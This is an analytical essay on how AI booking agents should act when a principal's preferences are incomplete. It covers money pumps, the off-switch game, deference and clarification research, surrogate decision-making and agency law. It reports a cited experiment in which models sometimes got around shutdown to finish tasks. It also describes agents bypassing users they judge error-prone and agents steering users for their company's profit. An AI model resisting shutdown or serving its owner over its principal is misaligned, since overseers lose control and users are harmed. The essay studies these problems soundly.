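Petersen was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who argue that agents with incomplete preferences end up following dominated strategies. In their example, two people share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy below both and the other ranks it above both. The first vetoes exchanging mushroom for anchovy and the second vetoes exchanging anchovy for pepperoni, so they may be stuck with mushroom. They could do better by using a lottery to decide when each gives up their veto, arranged so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. Overall, they would then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both want.

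Mira's two models can take the place of the two people. Suppose she wins a ticket in a prize draw, and it is equally likely to be for plain Lisbon or Barcelona. She can swap a Lisbon ticket for Barcelona, or a Barcelona ticket for Lisbon with the voucher. Under inertia, her agent refuses either swap, and her expected scores are (6, 6). If the agent commits before the draw to accept whichever swap she is offered, her expected scores are (6.5, 6.5). She still has a one-half chance of visiting Barcelona, but the Lisbon trip now always includes the voucher.

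An agent that makes this commitment behaves as if Mira ranked Lisbon with the voucher first, Barcelona second and plain Lisbon third. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents have an incentive to complete their preferences whenever one option is unranked against two versions of another option, one better than the other. They also conclude that only agents that act like utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies.

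Thornley replies that the argument works only against agents that veto any exchange which looks worse on one model. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule would see that accepting both swaps beats refusing both, so it would drop the plan of refusing both. Three plans remain:

| Plan | Expected scores |
|---|---|
| Accept whichever swap is offered | (6.5, 6.5) |
| Always end with Barcelona | (2, 10) |
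| Always end with Lisbon | (10.5, 2.5) |

Mira doesn't rank these plans, and the agent may pick any of them. It avoids the dominated plan without ranking Barcelona against plain Lisbon, and it may pick differently next month.

Wentworth objects that real agents seldom know which exchanges they will be offered, so small examples with every offer listed are misleading. But the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. Suppose it holds plain Lisbon, and that swapping to Barcelona brings a chance q of a further swap to Lisbon with the voucher, which it would accept. The swap to Barcelona then has expected scores of

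(2 + 9q, 10 − 7q).

It beats plain Lisbon's (10, 2) on both models only when q is greater than 8/9. Below that, the agent may stay with plain Lisbon. It may regret this later if the voucher trip turns out to have been available, but it didn't choose a worse plan given what it knew. A rule that required the swap on the grounds that it could turn out better and could never turn out worse would be the stronger kind of state-by-state deference, which led to a cycle among Mira's gambles on the urn.

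Anyone who thinks that avoidable losses will push agents to complete their preferences faces a dilemma. If the agent knows that a better series of exchanges is available, it can follow that series without completing its preferences. If it doesn't know, missing out gives it no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell can answer that a designer or a training process with more foresight might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. This may well happen, but it helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose the agent must pick a city now, and there is an equal chance that the site will later let Barcelona customers swap to Lisbon with the voucher or let Lisbon customers swap to Barcelona with a voucher. Whichever city the designer tells the agent to favour, Mira still has a 50 per cent chance of getting a trip without a voucher when she could have had the same trip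 with one.

Wentworth also objects to Petersen's rule, arguing that an agent that picks a plan at the start and keeps to it might as well have complete preferences from then on. Petersen replies that one run of choices doesn't show what else the agent could have picked. Both are partly right about bookings. On a single trip, the agent would seem to know exactly where Mira wants to go, but over a hundred trips it would sometimes choose one city and sometimes the other.

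The debate grew out of Thornley's proposal to give AI systems preference gaps of their own. The systems would have no preference between futures in which people shut them down at different times, so they wouldn't give anything up to prevent or hasten a shutdown. Such a system has to keep those gaps, whereas Mira's agent can commit to a complete plan for her weekend as long as it doesn't record that plan as her preference.

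### Agents that forget and agents that share a principal

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post about Gustafsson's book, questions the assumption that agents have no memory. Strictly, separability means that the options an agent turned down should not affect its later choices, even if it remembers them. A booking agent, however, might actually forget them. The rest of this discussion is my own inference from the arguments above.

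Suppose Mira's agent starts each session knowing only her value models, her current ticket and the latest offer. On Monday it swaps the voucher trip for Barcelona, and the session ends. On Tuesday it is offered plain Lisbon and can't tell that this is worse than the trip it gave up, so even a perfect implementation of the Caprice Rule would allow the swap. If the agent decides each offer by tossing a fair coin, Mira has a one in four chance of losing her voucher. A seller could also create this situation deliberately by waiting for a new session before making the second offer.

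An agent without a record has two safe ways to handle a series of swaps. It can follow inertia, which requires knowing only what Mira holds now but misses improvements that are two swaps away. Or it can use a fixed completion, such as an average with constant weights and scales, which gives the same ranking every day, so its swaps can't form a cycle. A tie-break protects her only if it amounts to a completion that respects her preferences. Suppose the agent settles unranked pairs alphabetically and the site sells plain Lisbon as "Atlantic Weekend". The agent will swap "Lisbon with voucher" for "Barcelona", and then "Barcelona" for "Atlantic Weekend", so Mira loses the voucher even though the rule involves no chance.

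If the designers want permissive choice to remain available across sessions, the agent needs a log. For each open booking, the log should show which offers the agent turned down, their scores at the time, and any plan it is still carrying out. A list of past bookings would leave out the voucher trip, which matters because the agent gave it up. Entries should lapse when the trip is over or when Mira changes her mind. Petersen's results assume stable preferences, so if she has stopped liking Barcelona since Monday, the agent shouldn't hold her to a refusal it made when she still liked it.

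Two agents can cause the same loss even if both have perfect memories. Suppose Mira's travel assistant swaps the voucher trip for Barcelona because of the architecture, and her bank's assistant then swaps Barcelona for Lisbon without the voucher to save money. Each can cite one of her value models, and neither has chosen anything worse than an option it turned down itself. The agents need a shared log of the options they have turned down, or Mira can put one in charge of the booking and let the other only make suggestions. If they belong to competing companies that won't share a log, both can follow inertia. The log also needs protection from sellers, who could use the refused offers to work out how much they could take away before the agents refused.

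## Deference: when to hand the choice back

Instead of choosing, Mira's agent can message her to ask "Lisbon or Barcelona?" and wait for an answer. Deference means handing a choice back to the principal or waiting for instruction. The mathematical case for it depends on the principal knowing something that the agent doesn't. If Mira has no preference between the cities, she may be no better placed to choose than her agent is, and the question takes up her time.

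### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, set out the standard argument for deference. A robot's goal is to maximise a human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. It is considering an action that would be worth U to her, where U may be negative. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which gives her U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.
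- It can announce the action and wait. She then allows it or switches the robot off, so she gets either U or 0.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives her the better of U and 0 in every case. On average, it beats the best of the robot's other options by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

The first term is the benefit she would miss if the robot always switched itself off. The second is the harm she would suffer if it always acted. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

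Suppose Mira holds a ticket for Lisbon with the voucher, and her complete ranking is u1 or u2 with equal probability. Her agent could exchange the ticket for one to Barcelona. She would lose 9 points under u1 and gain 7 under u2, so exchanging without asking is worth −1 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks, she agrees only under u2, so asking is worth 3.5 on average.

The argument works only if her answer depends on U. If she agreed with a fixed probability p whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth p times the expected value of U. That lies between the values of acting and doing nothing, so waiting could never be better than both. The same is true if she settles a preference gap by a mental coin toss, because the agent learns nothing from her answer about which trip is better for her.

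Her answer must also be reliable enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only if the human never makes mistakes. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, its reason to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the expected value of U moves away from zero.

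### Learning from answers that contain mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues recast this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message about it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, contains the first proofs. With Mira as the human, the game goes as follows:

1. Mira has a single utility function ν, which the agent doesn't know.
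2. She tells the agent which option she prefers in each of several pairs. Her impression of each option is off by a random amount, so some of her answers are wrong.
3. The agent uses her answers to work out how probable different versions of ν are.
4. It finds an option x that might improve on the status quo o, and then acts, does nothing or defers.
5. If it defers, Mira chooses between x and o and may again make a mistake.

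The agent's payoff is whatever Mira gets.

| Agent's action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Act | ν(x) |
| Do nothing | ν(o) |
| Defer | ν(x) if x looks better to her, otherwise ν(o) |

The best action depends on whether she makes mistakes and whether the agent is uncertain.

| | Agent has no uncertainty about ν | Agent is uncertain about ν |
|---|---|---|
| Mira never errs | Deferring ties with the better of the other two | Deferring is always optimal |
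| Mira sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of each |

Suppose the agent's estimate of how far x leads o has mean m and standard deviation q, and Mira's error on each option has standard deviation σ. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains m on average. The paper's expression for deferring simplifies to a gain of

m · Φ(m/s) + (q²/s) · φ(m/s), with s = √(q² + 2σ²),

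where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. Let m and σ both be 1. An agent with no uncertainty (q = 0) expects Mira to accept x 76 per cent of the time, so deferring gains 0.76 and acting gains 1. If q is 2 instead, deferring gains 1.26. Mira is just as prone to mistakes in both cases, but in the second she knows enough that the agent doesn't for her answer to be worth having.

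An agent that reduces its beliefs to a single estimate has no uncertainty, even if the estimate is inaccurate. Benavoli and colleagues point out that their conclusions hold for any such agent. They checked this with 1,000 simulated people, each of whom gave the agent 30 noisy preferences. An agent that used only the most probable utility function never deferred. Three other agents, which used different approximations of the full probability distribution, sometimes deferred and differed little from one another.

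The zero follows from the theorem, so the simulation adds little evidence for it, but it shows how an agent can misjudge Mira badly and still calculate that there is no point in asking her. It is less clear how far this applies to language-model agents, because they don't normally calculate expected utilities before deciding whether to ask.

Both versions of the game also assume that the principal and the agent agree about the facts. Benavoli and colleagues accept an objection by Garber and others that the guarantees can fail when the two disagree. Mira might approve Barcelona because she hasn't heard that the museums will be on strike. An agent that defers should therefore tell her what it knows and ask what she wants.

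### The cost of asking

Benavoli and colleagues next add a cost for each message, including the extra message that deferring requires. An agent with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a person who never errs, because the person's answer can only confirm what the agent already believes. An uncertain agent defers only if the expected benefit of the person's answer at least equals the cost.

They conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise messages. This is good advice if the penalty is just a setting that makes the agent quieter. But an interruption takes up Mira's time, and an agent that ignores this will ask her too often.

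Some companies would also profit from too many questions. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" strategy, in which the agent recommends whatever the person is most likely to accept instead of whatever would help her most. If the agent knows her utilities and she never errs, she will accept any improvement on the status quo, however small. The agent can then offer Mira a slightly better hotel, then one slightly better than that. Benavoli and colleagues note that companies that charge by use earn more from such exchanges.

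If Mira wants her agent to ask in certain cases regardless of the expected benefit, she needs a rule that the agent can't trade off against other goals. Benavoli and colleagues develop such a rule for instructions to shut down. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 20 points for obeying, and disobeying could gain at most 9 points per booking. The bonus outweighs the maximum gain from two bookings (18 points) but not from three (27 points). An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the agent couldn't rank those plans against each other. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, which ranks plans first by whether they obey the instruction and uses the bookings only to break ties.

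The same structure would suit an instruction such as "ask me before you spend more than €500", which is clear and easy to follow. It works less well for instructions that are vague or that an agent can't be sure of meeting. For example, if an absolute ban on killing took priority over everything else, a robot could never drive to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone.

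Writing the rule into an agent's instructions may not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and others in which several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around a shutdown to finish their tasks. Newer models have since replaced these.

### How forced answers discourage deference

The results above assume that Mira has one utility function. If she has two and must pick an option from every pair, an agent that assumes she has one will mistake her reversals for errors. If it also uses a single estimate of her utilities, it will never defer to her.

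In the earlier example of forced answers, Mira picked Lisbon with the voucher over Barcelona 73 per cent of the time. An agent that learns only the averages of her two models, 7 for Lisbon and 6 for Barcelona, values asking her at

0.73 × 7 + 0.27 × 6 = 6.73,

which is less than the 7 it expects from booking Lisbon without asking. The agent regards the times when she would pick Barcelona as mistakes that it should prevent.

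Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let her say that two options are incomparable, and to have the agent learn several utility functions from such answers. The payoffs are then lists of scores, one for each function, and one action is better than another only if it dominates it. They also assume that when the agent defers, Mira keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. Their Proposition 5 gives four results:

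- If she is rational and the agent is certain of her utilities, no other action dominates deferring.
- If she is rational and the agent is uncertain, the same holds.
- If she is prone to error and the agent is certain, another action always dominates deferring.
- If she is prone to error and the agent is uncertain, the answer depends on the case.

Forced answers made a rational person with a gap in her preferences look error-prone, which gave the agent a reason to bypass her. The proposition removes that reason. The researchers also expect agents to defer more often under this approach, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

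But the fact that no other option dominates asking is only a weak reason to ask. Suppose Mira holds the Lisbon ticket with the voucher and her agent knows both her value models exactly. If the agent asks about Barcelona, she keeps Lisbon, which scores (11, 3) on the two models. If it exchanges the ticket without asking, she gets (2, 10). Neither result dominates the other, so under the proposition the agent may ask but doesn't have to. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply where one action is strictly better, and that otherwise the agent remains undecided. If asking also lowers each score by a point, she ends up with (10, 2), and asking is dominated by doing nothing, which leaves her with (11, 3).

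The third result in the list needs the same restriction. If Mira picks at random between Lisbon with the voucher and Barcelona, deferring has expected scores of (6.5, 6.5), and neither trip dominates that.

The sealed boxes from the discussion of risk illustrate a more serious problem with the second result. Suppose Mira holds the right box, which has expected scores of (6, 6), and the agent could exchange it for the left box plus the voucher, which has (7, 7). The agent can't see inside the boxes, but Mira can look before she answers. However the coin landed, she will find two trips that she doesn't rank, so she will keep the right box. Deferring therefore has expected scores of (6, 6), and exchanging the boxes without asking dominates it. The published proof applies the argument for a single utility function to each function separately. That argument requires Mira to end up with the option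 that scores higher on each function, but she keeps the status quo whenever the functions conflict. Someone who accepts state-by-state deference may still think the agent should leave her with the right box, but the expected scores don't support that.

### What a question is worth to Mira

Now suppose Mira holds no ticket and asking her a question lowers the score by one point on each model. If she has a settled ranking that the agent doesn't know, and u1 and u2 are equally likely to represent it, asking is clearly worthwhile. The agent's best booking without asking is Lisbon with the voucher.

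| Mira's actual ranking | Book Lisbon with voucher unasked | Ask, then book her choice |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | 11 | 10 |
| u2 | 3 | 9 |
| Average | 7 | 9.5 |

The averages give a point on u2 the same weight as a point on u1, but asking does better than booking either city without asking as long as a u2 point is worth between one sixth of a u1 point and eight u1 points. Asking also remains worthwhile if Mira sometimes names the wrong city, as long as she does so less than about 31 per cent of the time.

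Strong evidence about her ranking makes the question less useful. On equal scales, the agent should ask only when the probability of u1 lies between 1/9 and 6/7. If her past bookings make u1 99 per cent likely, booking Lisbon is worth 10.92 and asking is worth 9.99. Low stakes also make the question less useful. For a choice that matters a tenth as much, such as which of two cafés to reserve, her answer would add 0.35 points, but asking would still subtract 1 point.

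Asking Mira does her no good if she has a preference gap and merely picks a city. She ends up with Lisbon at (10, 2) or Barcelona at (1, 9), whereas the same trips would have scored (11, 3) and (2, 10) if the agent had booked them without asking. If she picks Lisbon, being asked lowers her scores by exactly as much as losing the voucher would. If she tosses a coin, her expected scores are (5.5, 5.5), but they would have been (6.5, 6.5) if the agent had tossed it without asking.

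The agent may not know whether Mira has a settled ranking. As a rough guide, asking her gains 2.5 points if she has one and loses 1 point if she doesn't, compared with choosing the same trip without asking. The agent should ask if the chance that she has a ranking is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. So an agent that knows little about Mira should usually ask her the first time such a choice comes up.

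If she replies that she can't choose between food and buildings, the agent can reuse that answer. She loses one point by being asked, which is a tenth of a point per booking over ten similar bookings. If the agent forgets her answer and asks again every time, she loses a full point per booking and the agent learns nothing new.

### What she may gain by deciding for herself

These calculations count only the trip and the interruption. Mira may also want to decide where she spends her holidays, even when she doesn't mind which city she visits. If deciding is worth 2 points to her on each model, being asked and picking Lisbon gives her (12, 4), which is better than having the agent book the same trip unasked. The value models should include this preference, and the agent can learn about it by asking Mira how much she wants the agent to decide for her.

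Her authority over the choice may matter even if she doesn't enjoy exercising it. It is her money and her weekend, and she may reasonably object to not being consulted even if she has no complaint about the trip. If she picks the city, she is also responsible for the choice. Wang observes that randomisation breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choices, which partly releases the agent from accountability. This would matter only if AI agents could be accountable for their choices, which he says most philosophers seem to doubt.

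A question can also prompt Mira to form a preference. Wang calls this resolving a hard choice, as opposed to picking. Suppose Mira decides she wants to see buildings this year. She now ranks Barcelona first, and her agent can use that preference when it books later trips. The original models don't capture this benefit. Asking and then booking Barcelona still scores (1, 9) on them, one point lower on each model than booking it without asking.

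Wang thinks no known technology lets an AI agent resolve the choice for her by revising its objectives as people revise their desires. Some systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but only within a framework that human designers set for their own purposes. Even if an agent could revise its objectives this way, Wang sees reasons for caution. Its new objectives might conflict with people's, its decisions would be harder to explain, and perhaps people should make some trade-offs between values themselves.

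### Whether the agent should always wait for a human

Ruth Chang thinks an AI system should hand every hard choice back to a person. She calls a choice hard when the options are on a par. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says systems must learn to recognise such choices and present them to us. She considers this necessary for alignment, though expensive.

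Her argument rests on her view that committing to one of two such options gives a person a reason to choose it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her example of a woman choosing a partner. Committing to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, whereas if she drifts into the relationship, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine might predict whom she would commit to, but its values will differ from hers unless she actually commits. In Mira's case, even if an agent correctly predicts that she would commit to Barcelona, its prediction doesn't give her the reason to go there that her own commitment would.

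Cherwell's interviewer objects that a system ignoring parity would go wrong only in hard cases, where either choice is reasonable anyway. Chang replies by comparing AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice might be acceptable, but a child who always went along would become what her parents wanted instead of making herself who she is.

The comparison is convincing for choices that shape a life, and for a long series of smaller ones, but much less so for one weekend away. It also doesn't show that people who are given the opportunity to commit will take it. Chang accepts that people can drift into the easiest option, though she thinks it a shame, and Mira may well do so if the agent asks her while she is at work.

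Wang disagrees with Chang about how often deference is appropriate. Chang holds that a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for human input, but Wang objects that she doesn't say which AI systems she means. A language model that gives advice can easily leave the decision to the user, but a self-driving car would constantly have to ask its driver to weigh comfort against progress, which would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of the car. Wang thinks the same is probably true of automated trading, healthcare and military uses of AI.

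Wang also points out that people have long let ordinary computer programs choose for them without expecting those programs to recognise hard choices. He acknowledges that the problem is more pressing with AI agents, because they are more general and people supervise them less directly.

Travel bookings rarely have to happen within seconds, but they can involve many small choices. If planning a weekend involves twenty unranked pairs, from seats to restaurants, and each question takes a point off the trip's value, asking about all of them takes off 20 points, more than the whole trip is worth on either model. The agent can ask about the city and choose the seats itself. When there is no time to ask during the task, the agent can ask in advance. For example, a self-driving car could ask its passengers before setting off how much delay they would accept for a smoother ride.

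Wang describes three ways an agent can handle a hard choice it has recognised: defer, pick or resolve. He and Chang agree that picking is sometimes inappropriate, at least when the decision-maker is human, but only Chang objects to tossing a coin for choices like Lisbon or Barcelona. Cases where picking seems wrong and there is no time to ask are therefore difficult for an agent that can't resolve choices. Wang thinks such cases would give some reason to try to build agents that can, but he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the risks.

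### When language-model agents ask

Language models often fail to ask a clarifying question even when the user could answer it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) finds that models given an underspecified query often settle on one interpretation and confidently give a wrong answer. Telling them to ask doesn't solve the problem, because they then either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. In Mira's case, one agent would book Lisbon without asking, another would ask her to confirm every detail, and a third would ask whether she had any preferences.

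Li and colleagues therefore train models in how and when to ask questions. They reward each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer. To teach the model when to ask, they add a reward or penalty that depends on whether the query was ambiguous. In tests covering questions about tables, passages of text and general knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter model did better than the strongest existing method they tested, which used a larger model.

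This method requires a correct answer, which Mira's choice may not have. If she says she can't choose, her reply doesn't raise the probability of any correct answer, so the training would treat the agent's question as a failure. Yet the agent learns from her reply that it may pick either city and needn't ask again.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. In one example from a simulated shop, an action fails because the customer left something out, and the system asks for the missing detail. The method scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. In the assistance game, a question's value also depends on what is at stake. Learning which of two equally likely cafés Mira prefers removes as much uncertainty as learning which of two equally likely cities she prefers, but the answer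 about cities is worth ten times as much if that choice matters ten times as much.

*AM-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents judge when to ask. It gives them the same task with full instructions and in six versions that leave something missing or ambiguous. It counts only explicit requests to the user for information or permission, not the agent's own checks, and compares each system's requests on these versions with its requests on the fully specified task. This separates agents that ask because something is missing from those that ask regardless, which a count of questions alone can't do.

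*LHAW* (2026) comes closest to measuring the quantities in the assistance game. It removes information from long tasks and gives agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, then records how often they ask, how many questions they ask and how much each question improves their performance. It also varies how much of a burden the agents believe questions to be. An agent that treats the user's time sensibly should ask fewer questions as that burden rises, dropping the least useful first.

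An agent can also state an assumption and go ahead, rather than asking or guessing silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write long answers, sorts their responses to underspecified requests into three groups: asking for clarification, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of noticing that anything is missing.

Stating an assumption can be better than asking, provided the booking is refundable. Suppose the agent reserves Lisbon with the voucher and tells Mira it assumed that price and food matter most to her. Reading the message lowers her score by 0.2 points, and replying to change the booking lowers it by another point. If she has a settled ranking, she gets 10.8 under u1 and 8.8 under u2, an average of 9.8, compared with 9.5 when the agent asks first. If she has a gap and lets the booking stand, she loses 0.2 points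 on each model, compared with 1 point when the agent asks first. But the agent chooses the default, which gives companies another chance to steer customers who are torn.

*AM-Bench*, *LHAW* and the training method of Li and colleagues all assume that the missing information exists. In *LHAW*, for instance, the tool that answers the agent's questions can see the complete original instructions. A simulated user who sometimes said she had no preference would test whether the agent accepts that answer, makes a permissible choice and stops asking.

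## Where the comparison with a human adviser holds and where it fails

Doctors, relatives and brokers also deal with people who haven't ranked their options, and medicine and law have rules for how they should do it. A designer might borrow these rules for an AI agent, but each rule suits a person in a particular position, and some rely on abilities that software may lack.

### Advisers and surrogates

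An adviser leaves the decision with the client. A doctor explains the treatments, perhaps recommends one, and follows the patient's informed decision. If the patient has no preference between two treatments, the doctor can describe them more fully, give her time, or suggest one to settle the matter, but starts neither until she agrees.

A surrogate makes decisions for a patient who can't. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* sets out the usual order of guidance. The surrogate first looks for written instructions, which most patients haven't left. Without them, the surrogate should follow the substituted judgment standard and make the decision the patient would have made if she were able to. If that is impossible, the surrogate should follow the best interests standard and choose whatever objectively serves the patient's interests.

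Neither the substituted judgment standard nor the best interests standard helps much with a preference gap. If the patient would have been torn between two treatments, she would have gone back and forth and then picked one, so asking what she would have decided doesn't settle the choice. And if one treatment offers more years and the other better ones, her interests may not favour either.

The paper's own proposal, the mixed judgment standard, does give an answer by having the surrogate ask, "What would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" The values come from the patient, but the surrogate weighs them in their own way. In the paper's example, Phil is a retired philosopher who devoted his life to rational inquiry and his family. Late in life he became so anxious that even minor decisions frightened him. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious on a respirator. His daughter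 imagines caring about what he cared about, deliberates as she normally would, and decides to stop the respirator.

The paper claims that the mixed standard has an advantage here over the "endorsed life" approach of Phillips and Wendler (2014), under which surrogates promote the life the patient valued. A patient may have valued several things that now conflict, and that approach doesn't specify how the surrogate should choose between them. Under the mixed standard, the surrogate settles the conflict by deliberating.

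However, two surrogates can adopt the same values and weigh them differently. Phil's son might have kept the respirator on. The decision would then depend on which child the hospital appointed, so the mixed standard would work like permissive choice with the surrogate breaking the tie. Phil might be content with that, because he trusted his children. A program's way of weighing values comes from the company that built it, and few people trust a company the way Phil trusted his children.

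### Whether there is a fact about what the patient would have chosen

*What the patient would have decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen, 2006) raises a deeper objection to substituted judgment. The standard doesn't specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be, or in what circumstances she is deciding. The surrogate could imagine her just before she lost the ability to decide, but illness may already have clouded her judgement by then. Imagining her at her sharpest may give a different answer. Imagining her as she typically was may give no answer, since someone who was mildly depressed for most of his life might have been too indifferent to decide. An idealised version of the patient never existed, so it is hard to see how following its decision respects her autonomy. In Phil's case, the younger Phil would probably have wanted the respirator off, while the older,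 anxious Phil would probably have found the decision too daunting.

This problem is different from a preference gap. Phil could have held a firm view at every age, but if those views differed, there would still be no single answer. A surrogate could also specify his age, mood and circumstances exactly and find that he would have been torn. A model set can represent both situations, with at least one value model for each version of Phil that might count. The surrogate's choice of version matters only if the models disagree, and in that case further facts about Phil may not settle the matter.

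Even a definite answer about what someone would choose may carry less authority than a choice they actually make. Broström and Johansson argue in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?* that the usual moral reasons for letting people make their own choices don't seem to apply to hypothetical ones. Suppose a perfect simulation of Mira's deliberation showed that she would come to prefer Barcelona. Her agent would have excellent evidence about what would please her, but Mira would not have exercised any control over her weekend, and control is one reason people want to make their own decisions.

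Surrogates also mispredict patients. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* cites a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who found that surrogates got the patient's decision wrong in nearly a third of cases. Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, reply to three objections based on empirical research and conclude that none gives a reason to abandon the substituted judgment standard. In a separate paper, they criticise the way many studies measure accuracy. When a surrogate is uncertain, these studies record a prediction that the patient would accept treatment, because doctors treat by default unless someone refuses. A booking agent would make the same mistake if it recorded "I can't choose" as a preference for whichever trip it had preselected.

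The closest medical counterpart to an AI agent is probably the patient preference predictor, a statistical model that uses the preferences of similar people to predict what a patient would want. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses an 88-year-old man, Mr T, whose cancer has spread to his brain. He can't speak and has no family or friends, and his doctors wonder whether they can use population data to predict if he would want feeding and breathing tubes. Sharadin argues that reasonable people will disagree about which characteristics such a model should use and how much weight each should get. Religion seems relevant, but a preference for basketball over American football doesn't, even if it predicts treatment choices. Several equally reasonable models may therefore make conflicting predictions about Mr T.

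Sharadin proposes giving the competing models equal weight as evidence, because he thinks that picking one of them would be viciously arbitrary. His proposal avoids the problem of scales that arises when value models are averaged, since these models all estimate the same thing, the probability that Mr T prefers a treatment. But it assumes that there is a preference to predict. If Mr T would have been torn, a combined estimate of 55 per cent describes the models' uncertainty about a preference he doesn't have, rather than a slight leaning towards the tubes.

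Most of this guidance exists because the patient, unlike Mira, can't answer questions. *A Mixed Judgment Standard* rejects using its method on patients who can still decide, because knowing a patient's values doesn't show how she would use them to decide, and making the decision is itself part of her autonomy. Mira's agent comes closest to being a surrogate when an offer is about to lapse while she is on a plane and can't be reached, but even then she could have left it instructions that morning.

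### Implied authority and loyalty

A better model for a booking agent is the legal agent, who acts on a principal's behalf and under her control. Riedl and Desai describe how the law handles incomplete instructions in *AI Agents and the Law*. A legal agent must obey the principal's instructions, but also has implied authority to do what he or she reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose the principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. tomorrow for no more than $100. UPS charges $95 and the postal service $75. The agent may reasonably choose UPS because of recent problems with the mail. An agent who spends $150 has probably exceeded this authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

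Implied authority has a different basis from permissive choice within a budget, though the two look alike. It covers anything the principal left unsaid, whether she has strong views about couriers that she forgot to mention or no views at all. If Mira asks for a pleasant weekend under €500, both cities fall within her agent's authority whether or not she prefers one. The law therefore protects the agent from blame for either booking, but asking her first might still have been useful.

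Legal agents also owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act only for the principal's benefit. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, an AI agent finds an item for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the second seller. The user would have preferred the lower price and may never learn that it existed. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty.

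The duty of loyalty also restricts the agent where the principal has no preference. Permissive choice lets Mira's agent book Barcelona even if it does so because a hotel there pays the agent's owner a commission. But agency law bars agents from using their position to obtain material benefits, and a human who chose Barcelona for the commission would be disloyal even if Mira loved the trip. Dominance and permissive choice restrict only which option the agent takes, while loyalty also restricts its reasons for taking it. A designer who adds a duty of loyalty to permissive choice can let the agent decide by a coin toss or Mira's tie-break, but not by how much its owner would profit.

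Human travel agents face the same temptation, but the means of controlling it differ. The law disciplines human agents with financial and even criminal penalties, which software agents don't face, as Desai and Riedl (2026) note in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They therefore advise against applying agency law directly to software. Instead, they treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to meet them. One is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that one computer system accepts from another. An API can hold software to a limit more strictly than any human can be held. If the payment system rejects anything above €500, Mira's agent can't overspend, however badly it misreads her.

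Loyalty is harder to build in this way, because the payment system receives the same request for Barcelona whether the agent tossed a coin or chose the trip with the higher commission. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI systems to be loyal as well as helpful, honest and harmless. An auditor could then test for loyalty by checking whether bookings for customers who are torn between options change when the commissions do.

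### Refusing a pick before it takes effect

Mira can turn down an adviser's suggestion before anything happens, whereas an AI agent may already have paid. But this is a difference between advising and acting, and people do both, as when a broker commits a client to a trade while the client is asleep. Wang's argument is about systems that make decisions themselves, not language models that only advise.

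Desai and Riedl note that AI agents may make mistakes more often than humans, and with worse consequences, because they act so fast. Other people also rely on what an agent does. In one case they cite, Air Canada was held liable after its customer-service software promised a passenger a price the airline didn't want to offer. Desai and Riedl propose using explanations of an agent's actions to help users prevent mistakes or reverse them. A booking agent could show Mira the trip, the price and the reason for the choice, then hold the reservation for an hour.

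Being able to refuse protects her mainly against mistakes about preferences she already has. If the agent proposes a flight at five in the morning, she can say no. But she doesn't prefer either Barcelona or Lisbon to the other, so no preference would lead her to refuse whichever one it proposes. The agent's pick may therefore decide where she goes, even though she approved it. The same is true of a human adviser's recommendation to a client who is torn. Being able to refuse doesn't make the tie-break harmless, but it still matters because it gives her the final say and an opportunity to form a preference.

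### Deliberating about a choice and answering for it

A more fundamental difference may be that people can resolve hard choices, while AI agents can only pick. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. Resolving a choice, in his sense, takes deliberation that changes whoever is deliberating, not new information about the options. For example, if Sartre's student resolves to join the Free French, he also changes who he is.

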